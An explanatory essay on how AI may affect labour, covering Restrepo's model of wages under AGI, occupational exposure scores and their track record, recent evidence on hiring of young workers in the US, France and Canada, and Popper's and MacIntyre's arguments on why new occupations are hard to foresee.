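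This model has no N. It starts from a complete list of valuable work, and Restrepo assumes that every item can be done with a finite amount of compute. If the list includes tasks that nobody has invented yet, machines' ability to do them is an assumption rather than a finding, as people's ability to do new tasks was in the earlier models.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work must increase for output to keep rising, unless each unit of it becomes infinitely valuable. His examples include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Supplementary work could stay fixed while everything else grew, without its price rising excessively. Hospitality, design and customer support might be examples, and he suggests that the work of academic economists might be another.

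As compute grows, machines take over all bottleneck work. If only people did some of it, output of that work would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and an extra unit would become increasingly valuable until it was worth using compute to produce it. Comparative advantage doesn't prevent this, because when one trading partner is vastly larger than the other, it produces both goods itself and sets their relative price. Here the machines are the larger partner.

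People can still work alongside the machines, but compute now sets their pay. An hour of a person's work is worth the compute it saves, so

W = A × CEU

where W is the wage, A is the output from one more unit of compute, and CEU, the compute-equivalent units, is the compute needed to replicate the worker in the most computationally demanding task that worker can do. The same kind of limit applied to the clerk who had to match a machine's price for client calls.

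In the long run neither A nor the CEU rises with the size of the economy, so wages stop growing while output keeps growing. If workers earn 60 in an economy that produces 100 and their total pay stays the same, their share falls to 6% when output reaches 1,000 and 0.6% when it reaches 10,000. Restrepo concludes that the labour share tends to zero and nearly all income goes to the owners of compute.

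Restrepo's own figures suggest that this could take a while. He cites estimates of 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second for one human brain and 10^21 for all the world's computers. Eight billion brains would then have between 8,000 and 8 million times the capacity of the computers. If replicating a worker takes as much compute as a brain uses, the world's computing capacity would have to double 13 to 23 times to match that of people. But the figure for computers comes from a 2023 estimate, and a machine may need far less compute than a brain for many tasks, so the gap could be much smaller. *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a *Fortune* article on the paper, gives about 10^18 for all human brains combined, which is Restrepo's upper figure for a single brain.

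#### Whether workers would be better off

Labour's share of income can shrink while pay rises. Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before, because they could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. In a competitive economy that uses its resources efficiently, they must earn at least as much outside the zone as they could produce inside it.

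The argument fails if production requires something else that is scarce, such as land, because the people in the zone would have to compete for it with the rest of the economy. Restrepo accepts this, but expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy. He also shows that the combined income from wages and such resources would still rise, though workers who own no land might not share in the gain.

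In *Discussion*, a comment in the same conference volume, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider the gains for workers much less certain than Restrepo does. He compares against an economy with no automation by compute, but workers today already live with partial automation, and it is unclear whether they would benefit from moving to full automation. In the past, wages have fallen when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. Thompson and colleagues also doubt that workers would keep earning what they add to output if the owners of AI systems gained overwhelming political power.

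The path of wages depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, machines take over a worker's tasks gradually and wages change continuously. If compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, each breakthrough can cause a sudden change. Workers whose skills machines can't yet replicate may earn a large premium, but they lose it all at once when machines take over the last of their tasks.

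Lichtenberg sees a resemblance in the pay of construction workers on American data centres, who earn about $81,800 a year, roughly 32% more than construction workers on other projects. But a building boom alone can explain that premium, so it is weak evidence that such a transition has begun.

Thompson and colleagues think the transition could be slow because compute may not keep growing as it has. Annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. Between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have, compared with 45-fold from more efficient hardware. But algorithms have theoretical limits too, and without gains in efficiency, doubling compute about doubles its cost. They also cite an analysis of computer vision in which employing people remained cost-effective for decades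 even if the cost of automation halved every year. This is a good reason to distinguish what machines can do from what firms will pay to automate. The analysis is less informative about general-purpose AI, which can spread the cost of one system over many tasks.

### Why some work might stay with people

Even machines that can do everything might leave some tasks to people because the machines' time has better uses. In *What Will Remain for People to Do*, Susskind compares such machines to the footballer Lionel Messi, who should not give up football to knit, even if he is the world's fastest knitter. Restrepo makes a similar point about supplementary work. Society might spend its compute on fusion energy or defence against asteroids and leave large parts of today's labour market unchanged.

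This reply is fairly convincing about employment but much less so about pay. In Restrepo's model, people keep doing supplementary work because their wages are lower than the cost of the compute needed to replace them. If their wages rose above that cost, firms would automate the work.

Buyers might also insist that a person do the work. Susskind's example is chess. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and people no longer seem to add anything to a team that includes a machine. But chess was more popular at the end of 2022 than at any time since 1972, because spectators care who is playing as well as who wins. He thinks people may also want a human to make decisions that call for moral judgment.

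Restrepo replies that enough compute can make up for a missing human touch. He asks whether anyone would keep a sick child away from a far better medical system because it wasn't human. This is persuasive for medicine, where patients mostly want to get well, but much less so for sport. Thompson and colleagues point out that sports fans pay partly to see human struggle and achievement, so it is hard to imagine any amount of compute replacing an athlete.

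Thompson and colleagues add that growth wouldn't depend on replacing athletes. Output could rise without limit if machines did only some tasks, provided those tasks were enough to sustain growth. How much of the economy the remaining human work would make up depends on what people spend more on as they become richer. Restrepo assumes constant returns to scale, under which doubling every kind of work doubles what people get out of it, and demand doesn't shift towards particular services as incomes rise. In reality, it shifts towards things like healthcare, education and entertainment. If people wanted humans to provide those services, and spent a growing share of their income on them, the labour share would not have to fall to zero.

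The best case for workers is that a few necessary tasks remain too hard for machines. Suppose people do only a tenth of the tasks and start with a tenth of income, and the elasticity of substitution is 0.8. If machines then become so cheap that labour is a thousand times more expensive relative to capital than before, the 2019 model's formula gives a labour share of about 31%. Buyers can't easily replace the human tasks with more of the machine-made ones, so a growing part of their spending goes to people. Restrepo reaches the opposite result because he assumes that a finite amount of compute could do every bottleneck task. A single necessary task that no amount of compute could do would be enough to keep wages rising with output.

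### AI in mathematical research

AI systems solved prominent open problems in mathematics in 2026. Few tasks are more complex than research mathematics, so these results are strong evidence against the assumption that people's advantage increases with the complexity of the work. They are less direct evidence against an advantage in new tasks, because mathematicians have been proving theorems for more than two thousand years, even though each new theorem is different. Acemoglu and Restrepo's model does not separate newness from complexity, since the newest task in it is always the most complex.

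Mathematics also resembles Go in that a computer can check the result, so an AI system can find out whether a formal proof is correct without asking anyone. Much new work has no such test. The employers of the first management analysts, for example, had to decide what good work looked like. AI's success in mathematics is weaker evidence that it can do tasks of that sort, though it would be rash to assume they will stay out of its reach.

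AI that can do research also affects the self-correction, because the scientists in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model determine how many new tasks are created. The number of scientists is fixed, and the model's main results hold only if that number is below a certain limit. Above the limit, the economy grows so fast that firms expect wages to rise steeply, which makes new tasks for people a poor investment. AI that does research would in effect add scientists and could take the economy past the limit.

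AI systems might also be better at automating tasks than at creating them, because an existing task comes with a description, examples and often a way of checking the result, while a new one has to be thought of first. If AI made automation permanently easier relative to the creation of new tasks, the labour share would settle at a lower level even if the self-correction still worked.

Measuring how long new tasks stay with people would test the assumption more directly. In the example with the 60% line, 30 years passed before a machine could do a new task. If AI could do new tasks within months of a firm inventing them, N could rise as fast as ever and the labour share would still hardly recover.

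## What forecasts of job loss measure

Most forecasts of job losses from AI start from an exposure score, which measures how many of an occupation's existing tasks a technology could do or speed up. Researchers take a list of tasks, usually O*NET's, rate each task by whether the technology could do it, and add up the ratings for each occupation. They then count the people in high-scoring occupations. That count is the number of people whose jobs consist largely of work that a machine might be able to do, though newspapers often report it as the number of jobs that will disappear.

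### Three headline numbers

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University published the best-known score in *The Future of Employment* (2013). They and a group of machine-learning researchers judged whether computer-controlled equipment, given enough data, could do all the tasks in each of 70 occupations. Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical classifier on these judgements. The classifier estimated a probability of automation for each of 702 occupations from nine O*NET ratings of things they expected to be hard for computers, such as originality, persuasion and finger dexterity. About 47% of American workers were in occupations with a probability above 70%. Frey and Osborne thought machines might be able to do that work within a decade or two.

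Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of automation, so every clerk counted towards the 47% of US workers at high risk, regardless of the tasks each one did. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected to this in a 2016 working paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They used an OECD survey in which people described their own jobs. Only 24% of bookkeeping clerks worked without any teamwork or face-to-face contact. They estimated how workers' answers related to Frey and Osborne's probabilities, and used the result to give each worker an individual probability. Only 9% of workers had a probability above 70%, both in the United States and on average across 21 countries.

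Both numbers are based on the same judgements about 70 occupations. The drop from 47% to 9% therefore comes from how the researchers added up the ratings, not from new evidence about machines. Some of the drop may be a statistical artefact, because predictions based on a few survey answers cluster around the average and rarely reach the 70% threshold. Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini repeated the exercise for the OECD in 2018 with finer occupational data and got 14%.

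*GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI and elsewhere, applied the same approach to large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. It counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. Human raters and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, each rated the tasks in O*NET. The paper's preferred score gives full weight to tasks that a model could speed up by itself and half weight to tasks that it could speed up only with extra software.

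Suppose the raters decide that a model alone could halve the time for 8 of a bookkeeping clerk's 28 tasks, and that it could do the same for another 12 with extra software. Tasks that need extra software count half, so if the tasks are otherwise weighted equally, the clerk's score is (8 + 6)/28, or 50%. By this measure, about 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% had at least half.

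Frey and Osborne's 47% and Eloundou and colleagues' 80% are not forecasts of unemployment. Frey and Osborne wrote that they did not try to estimate how many jobs firms would actually automate. Eloundou and colleagues did not distinguish between a tool that replaces a worker and one that helps the worker finish sooner.

### How much the scores agree

Other researchers have rated tasks differently and reached different rankings. Michael Webb compared the wording of task descriptions with that of patents, while Edward Felten and colleagues used AI's progress on standard tests. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) reports a correlation of only 0.31 between their scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

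Schaal tried to build a score that would not go out of date as AI improved. It is based on Moravec's paradox, the observation that many tasks that are easy for people, such as walking through a cluttered room, are hard for machines, while some that are hard for people are easy for machines. AI models rated about 19,000 O*NET tasks on features such as how much people differ in their ability to do them and how much digital data exists about them. Managers, scientists and engineers had the highest exposure scores, and maintenance, farm and construction workers had the lowest.

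The correlation with Eloundou and colleagues' score was 0.72, even though the raters' instructions were completely different. Ratings from different reasoning models also had correlations above 0.8 with one another. This is good evidence that AI raters are consistent but weaker evidence that they are right, because the models learned from much the same text and could make the same mistakes.

A better test is whether people use AI for the tasks that raters picked out. Schaal cites a study of conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, in which the correlation between Eloundou and colleagues' score and actual use was above 0.7. So the ratings predicted fairly well which work people would bring to a language model.

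Scores for language models had the advantage of being about a technology that already existed, and they put software development and writing near the top and roofing near the bottom. Frey and Osborne's score, made a decade earlier for machines in general, had given software developers and writers each about a 4% probability of automation, and roofers 90%. Schaal finds no positive relationship between scores from before language models and newer ones. Frey and Osborne expected nine abilities, including originality, to protect workers, but originality protected them much less than predicted.

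### What happened to the exposed occupations

Between 2013 and 2023, the first of Frey and Osborne's two decades, American payrolls grew from about 136 million jobs to about 156 million. If the 47% had been a forecast of job losses, it would have been badly wrong so far.

Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez made a more careful check for the OECD in *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021). They used risk scores derived from Frey and Osborne's and followed employment in 21 countries from 2012. Employment grew by about 18% in low-risk occupations and by 6% in high-risk ones. Total employment rose in every country, and it rose faster in countries that had more high-risk work in 2012.

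The scores were reasonably good for ranking occupations but poor for estimating how many jobs would be lost. High-risk occupations still grew, though more slowly than others, as one would expect if machines were taking over some of their work.

Early evidence on AI gave less support even to the ranking of occupations by how replaceable they are. *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* (Aghion, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) followed French firms that adopted AI between 2017 and 2020. After adoption, their sales and employment rose relative to firms that had not adopted it, and employment also rose in occupations that other researchers had classified as replaceable by AI. The adopters may have taken some of that growth from competitors, so the total effect on jobs could be smaller or even negative. AI was also much less capable then than it is today.

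### Why a capable machine may not mean fewer jobs

Headlines often conflate the claims that AI can do a task, that firms will use AI for it, and that the occupation will shrink. An exposure score is evidence only about what AI can do. Firms may have good reasons not to use it, and the occupation may still grow if they do.

#### Cost and adoption

A firm will not automate a task if the machine costs more than the worker. This is why the clerk in the earlier example kept the client calls. The machine's cost includes connecting it to the firm's records, checking its output and paying for its mistakes. Ratings leave out these costs. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues criticise exposure scores for measuring whether automation is feasible while ignoring the economic, legal and social factors that decide whether and how fast it happens.

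Surveys of firms show that they can adopt AI without using it enough to change employment. Genre and Parpais (2026) report a Banque de France survey from February to April 2026 of French firms with at least 20 employees. About 67% used generative AI, including those only experimenting with it, and the share ranged from 64% of the smallest firms to 83% of those with 1,000 or more employees. Of the firms that used it, 31% had already seen productivity gains, or about a fifth of all firms. When asked what kept them from using it more, 38% named a lack of use cases as the main obstacle.

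That answer is a bit surprising in a country with a lot of office work that raters consider exposed. Some managers may not know what the systems can do, in which case adoption will probably speed up as they learn. Others may be right that the exposed tasks in their firm take too little time to be worth automating.

Researchers can measure the effect on jobs and wages directly once firms have installed the machines. Schaal cites Acemoglu and Restrepo's study of industrial robots in American local labour markets, in which one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. This is much better evidence of job loss than any exposure score, but researchers could not have collected it before the robots were in use.

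#### Tasks that depend on one another

Raters usually judge each task separately, but a worker's tasks often form a chain. Suppose a clerk closes the month's accounts in eight steps, and an AI system does each step correctly 98% of the time. A rater could reasonably mark all eight steps as exposed. If the errors are independent, the system completes all eight without a mistake only 85% of the time. Somebody has to find the mistakes in the other 15% of cases, and may have to check most of the accounts to find them.

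Scores can also understate the value of automation when tasks depend on one another. If a system is reliable enough to do all eight steps, the firm saves the time people spent passing work to one another as well as the time for each step. A small improvement in reliability can therefore greatly reduce the number of clerks the firm needs, and a list of tasks can't be used to predict when that will happen.

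Productivity research suggests the same gap between a task and a job. In the experiments that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues review, AI raised productivity by 20–60% in controlled trials and by 15–30% in field experiments. Gains were generally smaller still in observational studies of ordinary workplaces. More than 70% of the experiments tested simple tasks with clear goals, and few workers spend all day on such tasks.

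#### Demand

Suppose a clerk spends half the working day on tasks exposed to AI, and the firm uses AI to halve the time they take. The same amount of bookkeeping then needs 25% fewer hours, but bookkeeping also becomes cheaper, so customers may buy more of it.

How much more customers buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If clerks' pay is the only cost, as in the table, the price also falls by 25%.

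| Elasticity of demand | Bookkeeping sold (before = 100) | Hours of work (before = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 75 |
| 0.5 | 115 | 87 |
| 1 | 133 | 100 |
| 2 | 178 | 133 |

The same technology, with the same exposure score, can cut employment by a quarter or raise it by a third, depending on how much demand grows when the price falls. If clerks' pay is only 60% of the price, saving a quarter of their time per unit lowers the price by 15%, and the price elasticity of demand has to be almost 1.8 to keep total hours unchanged. An occupation is therefore more likely to shrink if its pay is a small part of the product's price.

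Cotton weaving is the standard example of job growth despite automation. The economist James Bessen found that machines took over 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth in the nineteenth century, yet the number of American weavers rose because people bought so much more cloth as it became cheaper. Machines kept saving labour in the twentieth century, but demand became less elastic because people already had most of the cloth they wanted. Further price cuts sold little more of it, and employment fell. A forecaster would need to know how much more of a product people will want at a price that nobody has yet charged.

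There is less reason to expect a boom like that in bookkeeping, since most firms want accurate accounts and have little use for twice as many. Demand could rise a great deal for software or legal advice, which many people go without because of the price.

### Accounting clerks and inventory clerks

Even a good forecast of which tasks will go can leave open whether an occupation will grow. In *Expertise* (2025), David Autor and Neil Thompson compare two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers were about to take over in 1980. By 2018 the results were almost opposite:

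| | Wages, 1980–2018 | Employment, 1980–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | +39% | −32% |
| Inventory clerks | −13% | +175% |

Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to the expertise the remaining tasks required. Computers took over the simpler parts of an accounting clerk's work, such as copying and adding up figures. The remaining work was harder, so pay rose and the number of clerks fell, as Gans describes. Inventory clerks lost some of the harder parts of their work, such as keeping track of stock. The remaining work, much of it moving and sorting goods, was open to many more people, so firms could hire more clerks at lower pay.

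Autor and Thompson found that wages tended to rise and employment to fall in American occupations where automation removed the less expert tasks. The reverse tended to happen where it removed the more expert ones.

An occupation can lose jobs and become better paid, or lose its most skilled tasks and hire more people. Both count as exposed under an exposure score. Adding a measure of expertise would probably improve the forecast, as long as the forecaster knew which tasks would disappear. It would not have brought the forecast close to 175%, because the growth of large warehouses and online shopping must also have created a lot of work for inventory clerks.

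### Young workers since 2022

Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, economists have been able to compare the scores with employment as generative AI spreads. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) provide the fullest American evidence in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, using records from the payroll company ADP up to June 2026. They followed the same firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees in total, and sorted occupations into five groups by Eloundou and colleagues' score.

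Overall employment in these firms has grown by about 6% since November 2022, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore estimate that employment of these young workers in the two most exposed fifths is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three, up from 15% in July 2025. Workers over 30 show no comparable gap, and employment of those aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10%.

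An occupation's exposure score is the same whether the worker is 24 or 45, so nobody could have predicted this difference from the scores. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at replacing knowledge people learn from books and courses than knowledge they pick up through years of practice. That is plausible, and it fits their finding that employment of young people fell most where workers mainly hand tasks over to AI, and was flat or rising where workers used it more as a collaborator. They measured how workers use AI from conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

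Exposure to AI also does not guarantee that an occupation will employ fewer young people. The number of young workers rose in about 30% of occupations in the most exposed fifth, compared with about 60% in the least exposed fifth.

Firms reduced employment mainly by hiring fewer young people. Young workers also quit or lost their jobs less often than before, and this drop was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Base pay changed little.

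The table shows the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25, after allowing for other differences between the occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several other explanations for this gap, and they do not claim that AI caused it.

| Allowing for | Difference in growth, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −18 |
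| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
| Working from home | −15 |
| Share of graduates | −9 |
| All three | −8 |

After allowing for all three, the difference is small enough to be chance. The share of graduates changes the result by far the most, and this is hard to interpret. Graduates may have had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI, but if AI replaces what people learn at university, allowing for education removes part of AI's own effect.

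There are other reasons to be cautious about attributing the gap to AI. Occupations more and less exposed to AI were already following different trends around the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data, which over-represent large firms. However, the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked. My best guess is that AI explains a good part of it, but I can't tell from the data how much.

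Lambert and Schindler (2026) think it is premature to blame AI, because the jobs most exposed to it are largely the same ones that people can do from home. They analysed data on 243 million new hires and 407 million online job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Remote work could plausibly discourage firms from hiring beginners, who are harder to train at a distance. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work, the gap in the payroll data only fell from 18 points to 15, which suggests that remote work explains some of the gap but not all of it.

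#### France and Canada

French evidence on hiring looks similar. In *Generative AI*, a Banque de France study of October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues combined official records of permanent contracts with a survey of firms' use of AI. They used a language model to rate how exposed the tasks in French occupations are to AI, taking account of the expertise, physical presence and human contact each task needs. Translators, journalists and word-processing operators were among the most exposed.

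Between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, a report on the study. That amounts to about 75,000 fewer hires a year in the exposed occupations. But the number of permanent contracts that ended also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed.

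The 75,000 is not a count of jobs lost. If employers used to hire 100 young people a year and lose 100, these percentages would mean that they now hire 72 and lose 77, so the number of young employees would fall by only five a year. Total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms. Young people looking for a first job are still worse off, because fewer positions open up.

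Canadian results give less support to the idea that AI is responsible for job losses. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, a Statistics Canada study published in January 2026, separated jobs that AI might replace from those it might help, and found that employment had generally grown between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of exposure to AI. A second Statistics Canada study, reported in CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026), found that hiring of young people had fallen, including in jobs with little exposure to AI. It found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially.

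Differences between countries could come from how quickly firms adopt AI, how easily they can dismiss people, or how researchers group occupations. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues review Danish studies that found effects of less than 1%. Together, these results are hard to reconcile with a large effect of AI everywhere, but it is equally hard to dismiss the American and French gaps as noise.

#### Freelancers

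Exposure should lead to losses most directly where customers buy single tasks. A client who pays for one translation on a freelancing site has no team to reorganise or employee to dismiss. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that demand on online labour markets fell by 20–50% for easily replaced skills, such as writing and translation, while demand for AI-related work rose. An early study that Schaal cites found much smaller effects after ChatGPT's release, with about 2% fewer orders and 5% lower earnings for freelancers in the most affected occupations. Even in these markets, a forecaster who knew which tasks were at risk could not have predicted from that alone whether the losses would be slight or severe.

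### How many jobs and how soon

Studies of employment since 2022 mostly compare workers who are more exposed to AI with those who are less exposed, and the gap between two groups doesn't reliably show how many jobs were lost in total. Suppose each group has 100 workers, and 10 people who would have become bookkeepers become nurses instead. The more exposed group now has 90 workers and the other has 110, a gap of 18%, although no jobs have disappeared. Similarly, the 19% gap among young American workers came with a fall of only about 2% in their total employment, because growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the decline in the others.

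*Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, the French Treasury, 2026) concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms' adoption is still modest. Firms' own plans do not suggest large job losses soon. In a European Central Bank survey of about 5,300 euro-area firms, those that planned to invest in AI also planned to hire more people over the next year than those that did not. This is weak evidence about AI's effect, because growing firms tend to both invest and hire, and we can infer little about the 2030s from one-year plans.

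Exposure scores don't include dates, so some researchers have asked experts to estimate them. Schaal describes a 2018 survey of people at AI conferences in which the median respondent expected AI to be able to do 60% of human tasks within ten years and gave a 50% chance that it could do 90% within 25 years. These dates are for when AI could do the tasks, and firms would still need time to adopt it.

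If firms shrink mainly by hiring less, total employment will respond slowly even when AI is replacing people. Suppose a tenth of a firm's clerks leave each year and the firm replaces only half of them. The firm will have 5% fewer clerks after a year and about 23% fewer after five, without dismissing anyone. Beginners are affected from the first year because there are fewer openings. The steady employment of experienced workers is therefore only mildly reassuring about the next decade, particularly if AI gets better at work that now takes years of practice.

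Once a technology exists, people can predict fairly well which tasks it will take over in the next few years, though nobody can do this for tasks that are not yet on any list. People can also reasonably guess that occupations full of the tasks it takes over will grow more slowly than others. Bookkeeping clerks, for example, will probably spend less time matching invoices with order forms in 2030 than they do today. Whether there will be a million clerks or half a million depends on what the systems cost, how often they make mistakes and how much bookkeeping work companies want at the lower price.

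## Why new tasks are harder to foresee

A forecaster may misjudge the number of bookkeeping clerks in 2030 by half a million, but at least knows what a bookkeeping clerk does. Nobody can say the same about an occupation that doesn't exist yet. The argument that new tasks are harder to foresee than losses has four premises:

1. Existing tasks are on lists, and forecasters can compare each one with what a machine does.
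2. New tasks are on no list.
3. To describe a new task fully is already partly to invent it.
4. Whether a new task becomes paid work depends on later inventions, tastes, incomes and rules.

All four are roughly true, but each needs qualifying, and some of what makes new work hard to predict also makes job losses hard to predict.

### Listed and unlisted tasks

Comparing a task with a machine is easy only if the machine exists. The people who rated O*NET's tasks in 2023 could try them on GPT-4. A forecast of job losses for 2040 depends on machines that nobody has built, so the forecaster has to predict inventions too. In 2003, driving was already on the list of tasks, but economists still classed it as work for people.

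Autor and Thompson argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that we can anticipate roughly what AI will learn to do, because models improve fairly regularly as they get larger and train on more data. They are less certain about what AI will remain unable to do and how much that will matter for jobs. They are highly confident that most adults in 2030 will have jobs much like today's, but less sure about 2040 and 2050.

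Forecasting a loss means answering a yes-or-no question about a task that somebody has already written down. Someone could get some of the answers right by tossing a coin for each task in O*NET, but guessing this way wouldn't produce a description of a task that isn't listed there.

Tasks that nobody has ever done are, almost by definition, on no list. But statisticians also count work as new when it has only recently become common enough for them to notice. Autor and Thompson point out that American statistical agencies did not recognise web designers before 1990, social media managers before 2005 or sommeliers before 2010. French restaurants had employed sommeliers for generations, so an American forecaster could have described the job in 1990, but it was hard to foresee how many Americans would pay for the service. Forecasters can look for this sort of new work in other countries, or in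 what only the rich buy now.

### Predicting an invention

The philosopher Karl Popper made the best-known argument that people cannot predict new knowledge. His target in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) was "historicism", his name for theories such as Marx's that claim to find laws of history and use them to predict its course. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, an essay on the book, gives his outline, which in substance is:

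- The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
- Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
- So nobody can predict the future course of history.
- So there can be no scientific theory of history that yields such predictions, and historicism collapses.

The argument depends mainly on the claim that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. Popper's reason was that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If someone in 1957 had understood how the internet would work, that knowledge would already have existed in 1957. Popper admitted this was not a logical proof. He said he had a separate proof that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results, and he published it in 1982.

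*Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from population growth and limited resources. He could not have known what people would later learn about producing food, managing land and limiting births. Forecasters who work from a list of threatened jobs similarly project from what exists and leave out what people will invent. This omission made Malthus's forecast too pessimistic, but it could also make a forecast too optimistic, because some of the inventions left out will be machines that take over more work.

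The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre developed Popper's point in *After Virtue* (1981) with an example that he credits to Popper. Someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. A companion asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes the rim, the spokes, the hub and perhaps the axle, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because the forecaster has just invented it. Similarly, anyone in 1980 who had fully described a web designer's work, including pages, links and browsers, would have invented a good part of the web.

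MacIntyre limited this argument to *radically* new concepts. A person who knows what a bird is and what a machine is can combine the two ideas and predict a flying machine. Most new jobs also seem to build on familiar concepts. A data scientist combines a statistician's work with a programmer's, and a social media manager does something like a press officer's work on social media. The strict argument therefore probably covers only a small part of new work.

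In *Tempering predictions of progress*, Ballor applies MacIntyre's distinction to a speech in which Bill Gates predicted advances in speech recognition, touch screens and tablets that could read handwriting. Ballor notes that these combined existing ideas, and all three are now commonplace. But correctly predicting a technology may not help much in predicting the jobs that follow. Millions of people now find passengers through an app on a touch screen, and foreseeing that kind of work from the touch screen would have taken many more guesses.

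MacIntyre also tried to support his claim with a result from logic. He argued that a computer program able to pick out some of the statements mathematicians will prove in the next ten years would need a general procedure for telling provable statements from unprovable ones. The logician Alonzo Church had shown that no such procedure exists. The argument fails because Church's result only rules out a procedure that gives the right answer for every statement, and a program that picks out some provable statements doesn't need one. Mathematicians also often foresee results in outline. Pierre de Fermat stated his last theorem about 350 years before Andrew Wiles proved it.

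*Popper and the Course of History*, in Mises Wire, makes a different objection to Popper. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that people don't have now, it is trivially true that nobody has it now. A professor could likewise tell a class that nobody can know the answers to the questions they don't know the answers to, but this wouldn't show that there are any such questions. The criticism of Popper's logic is fair, but it makes little difference to forecasts of work, because hardly anyone doubts that people will invent things, and the essay also accepts that they probably will.

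The same essay mentions people who foresaw television in the early twentieth century without knowing how to build a set. Popper himself allowed predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. An economist can therefore say that if AI makes legal advice much cheaper, people will buy more of it. Popper and MacIntyre give good reasons to expect that nobody can describe all new work in detail, but their arguments still allow many general predictions about it.

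### From a task to a paid job

People can know how to do something new for years before anyone earns a living from it. Autor and Thompson trace new occupations to changes in technology, tastes and the make-up of the population. Incomes and rules also matter. In 1990, for instance, the publicly funded network at the core of the American internet barred most commercial traffic, so a shop could not have sold shoes over it even if the web had been ready.

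Nigro's *Secular Stories Part 3* summarises three sources of unpredictability that MacIntyre lists besides radical invention. People cannot predict decisions they have not yet made, they try to outguess one another, and small accidents can have large effects. All three apply to new work. In 1993 CERN, the physics laboratory where the web began, decided to let anyone use its web software for free. If it had charged a fee, another system might have become popular instead and led to different jobs.

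A new occupation depends on several conditions, and each one makes it less likely to appear. Suppose that it needs a new technology, a large number of users, customers willing to pay and employers who decide to hire a specialist, and that each has an even chance if the previous one happens. The chance of all four is one in sixteen, or about 6%. A careful forecaster would be right to leave this occupation out of a report, along with each of 500 others like it, but about 31 of those 500 would appear.

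Losses also depend on costs, tastes and rules, which is why exposure to a technology is only weakly linked to job loss. But for an existing occupation, a forecaster usually knows where to find evidence about these factors. For example, Autor and Thompson expect that AI could let nurse practitioners diagnose illnesses that only doctors diagnose now, and that medical guilds will surely try to block the change. A forecaster can read the licensing rules and find out who is lobbying to keep them, which isn't possible for an occupation that doesn't exist yet.

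### Typists and web designers in 1990

In 1990 a forecaster could reasonably have predicted that there would be fewer typists. Offices had been using word processors for more than a decade, so the forecaster could see how they changed the work. Suppose a 20-page report goes through three drafts. On a typewriter, a typist who retypes each draft types 60 pages. On a word processor, if a tenth of the text changes each time, the typist types 20 pages for the first draft and 2 for each of the others, a total of 24, which is 60% less. The forecaster could also have noticed that managers were getting their own computers and could type short letters themselves. It would have been harder to predict how many fewer typists there would be, because people write more documents when documents are easier to produce.

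The job of web designer was much harder to foresee, but not impossible. At the end of 1990 Tim Berners-Lee had the first web browser and server running at CERN, and hardly anyone else knew. But millions of French households already had a Minitel, a small terminal for looking up telephone numbers and buying train tickets, and somebody had to lay out its screens. A well-informed forecaster could have predicted that businesses would need people to design what customers see on connected computers.

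That would have been a good prediction. The same forecaster might just as reasonably have predicted a boom in work on interactive television or CD-ROMs, and would have had little basis for choosing among these predictions. The outline also left open when the work would appear, what training it would need and how many people would do it.

Someone predicting social media managers would have had to foresee several more steps. The web had to spread, sites had to appear where ordinary people wrote to one another, and enough people had to use them for companies to want to be there. Companies also had to give the work to a specialist instead of leaving it to the press office. Enthusiasts already chatted on electronic bulletin boards in 1990, so people could have imagined the online conversations more easily than a paid job handling them for a company.

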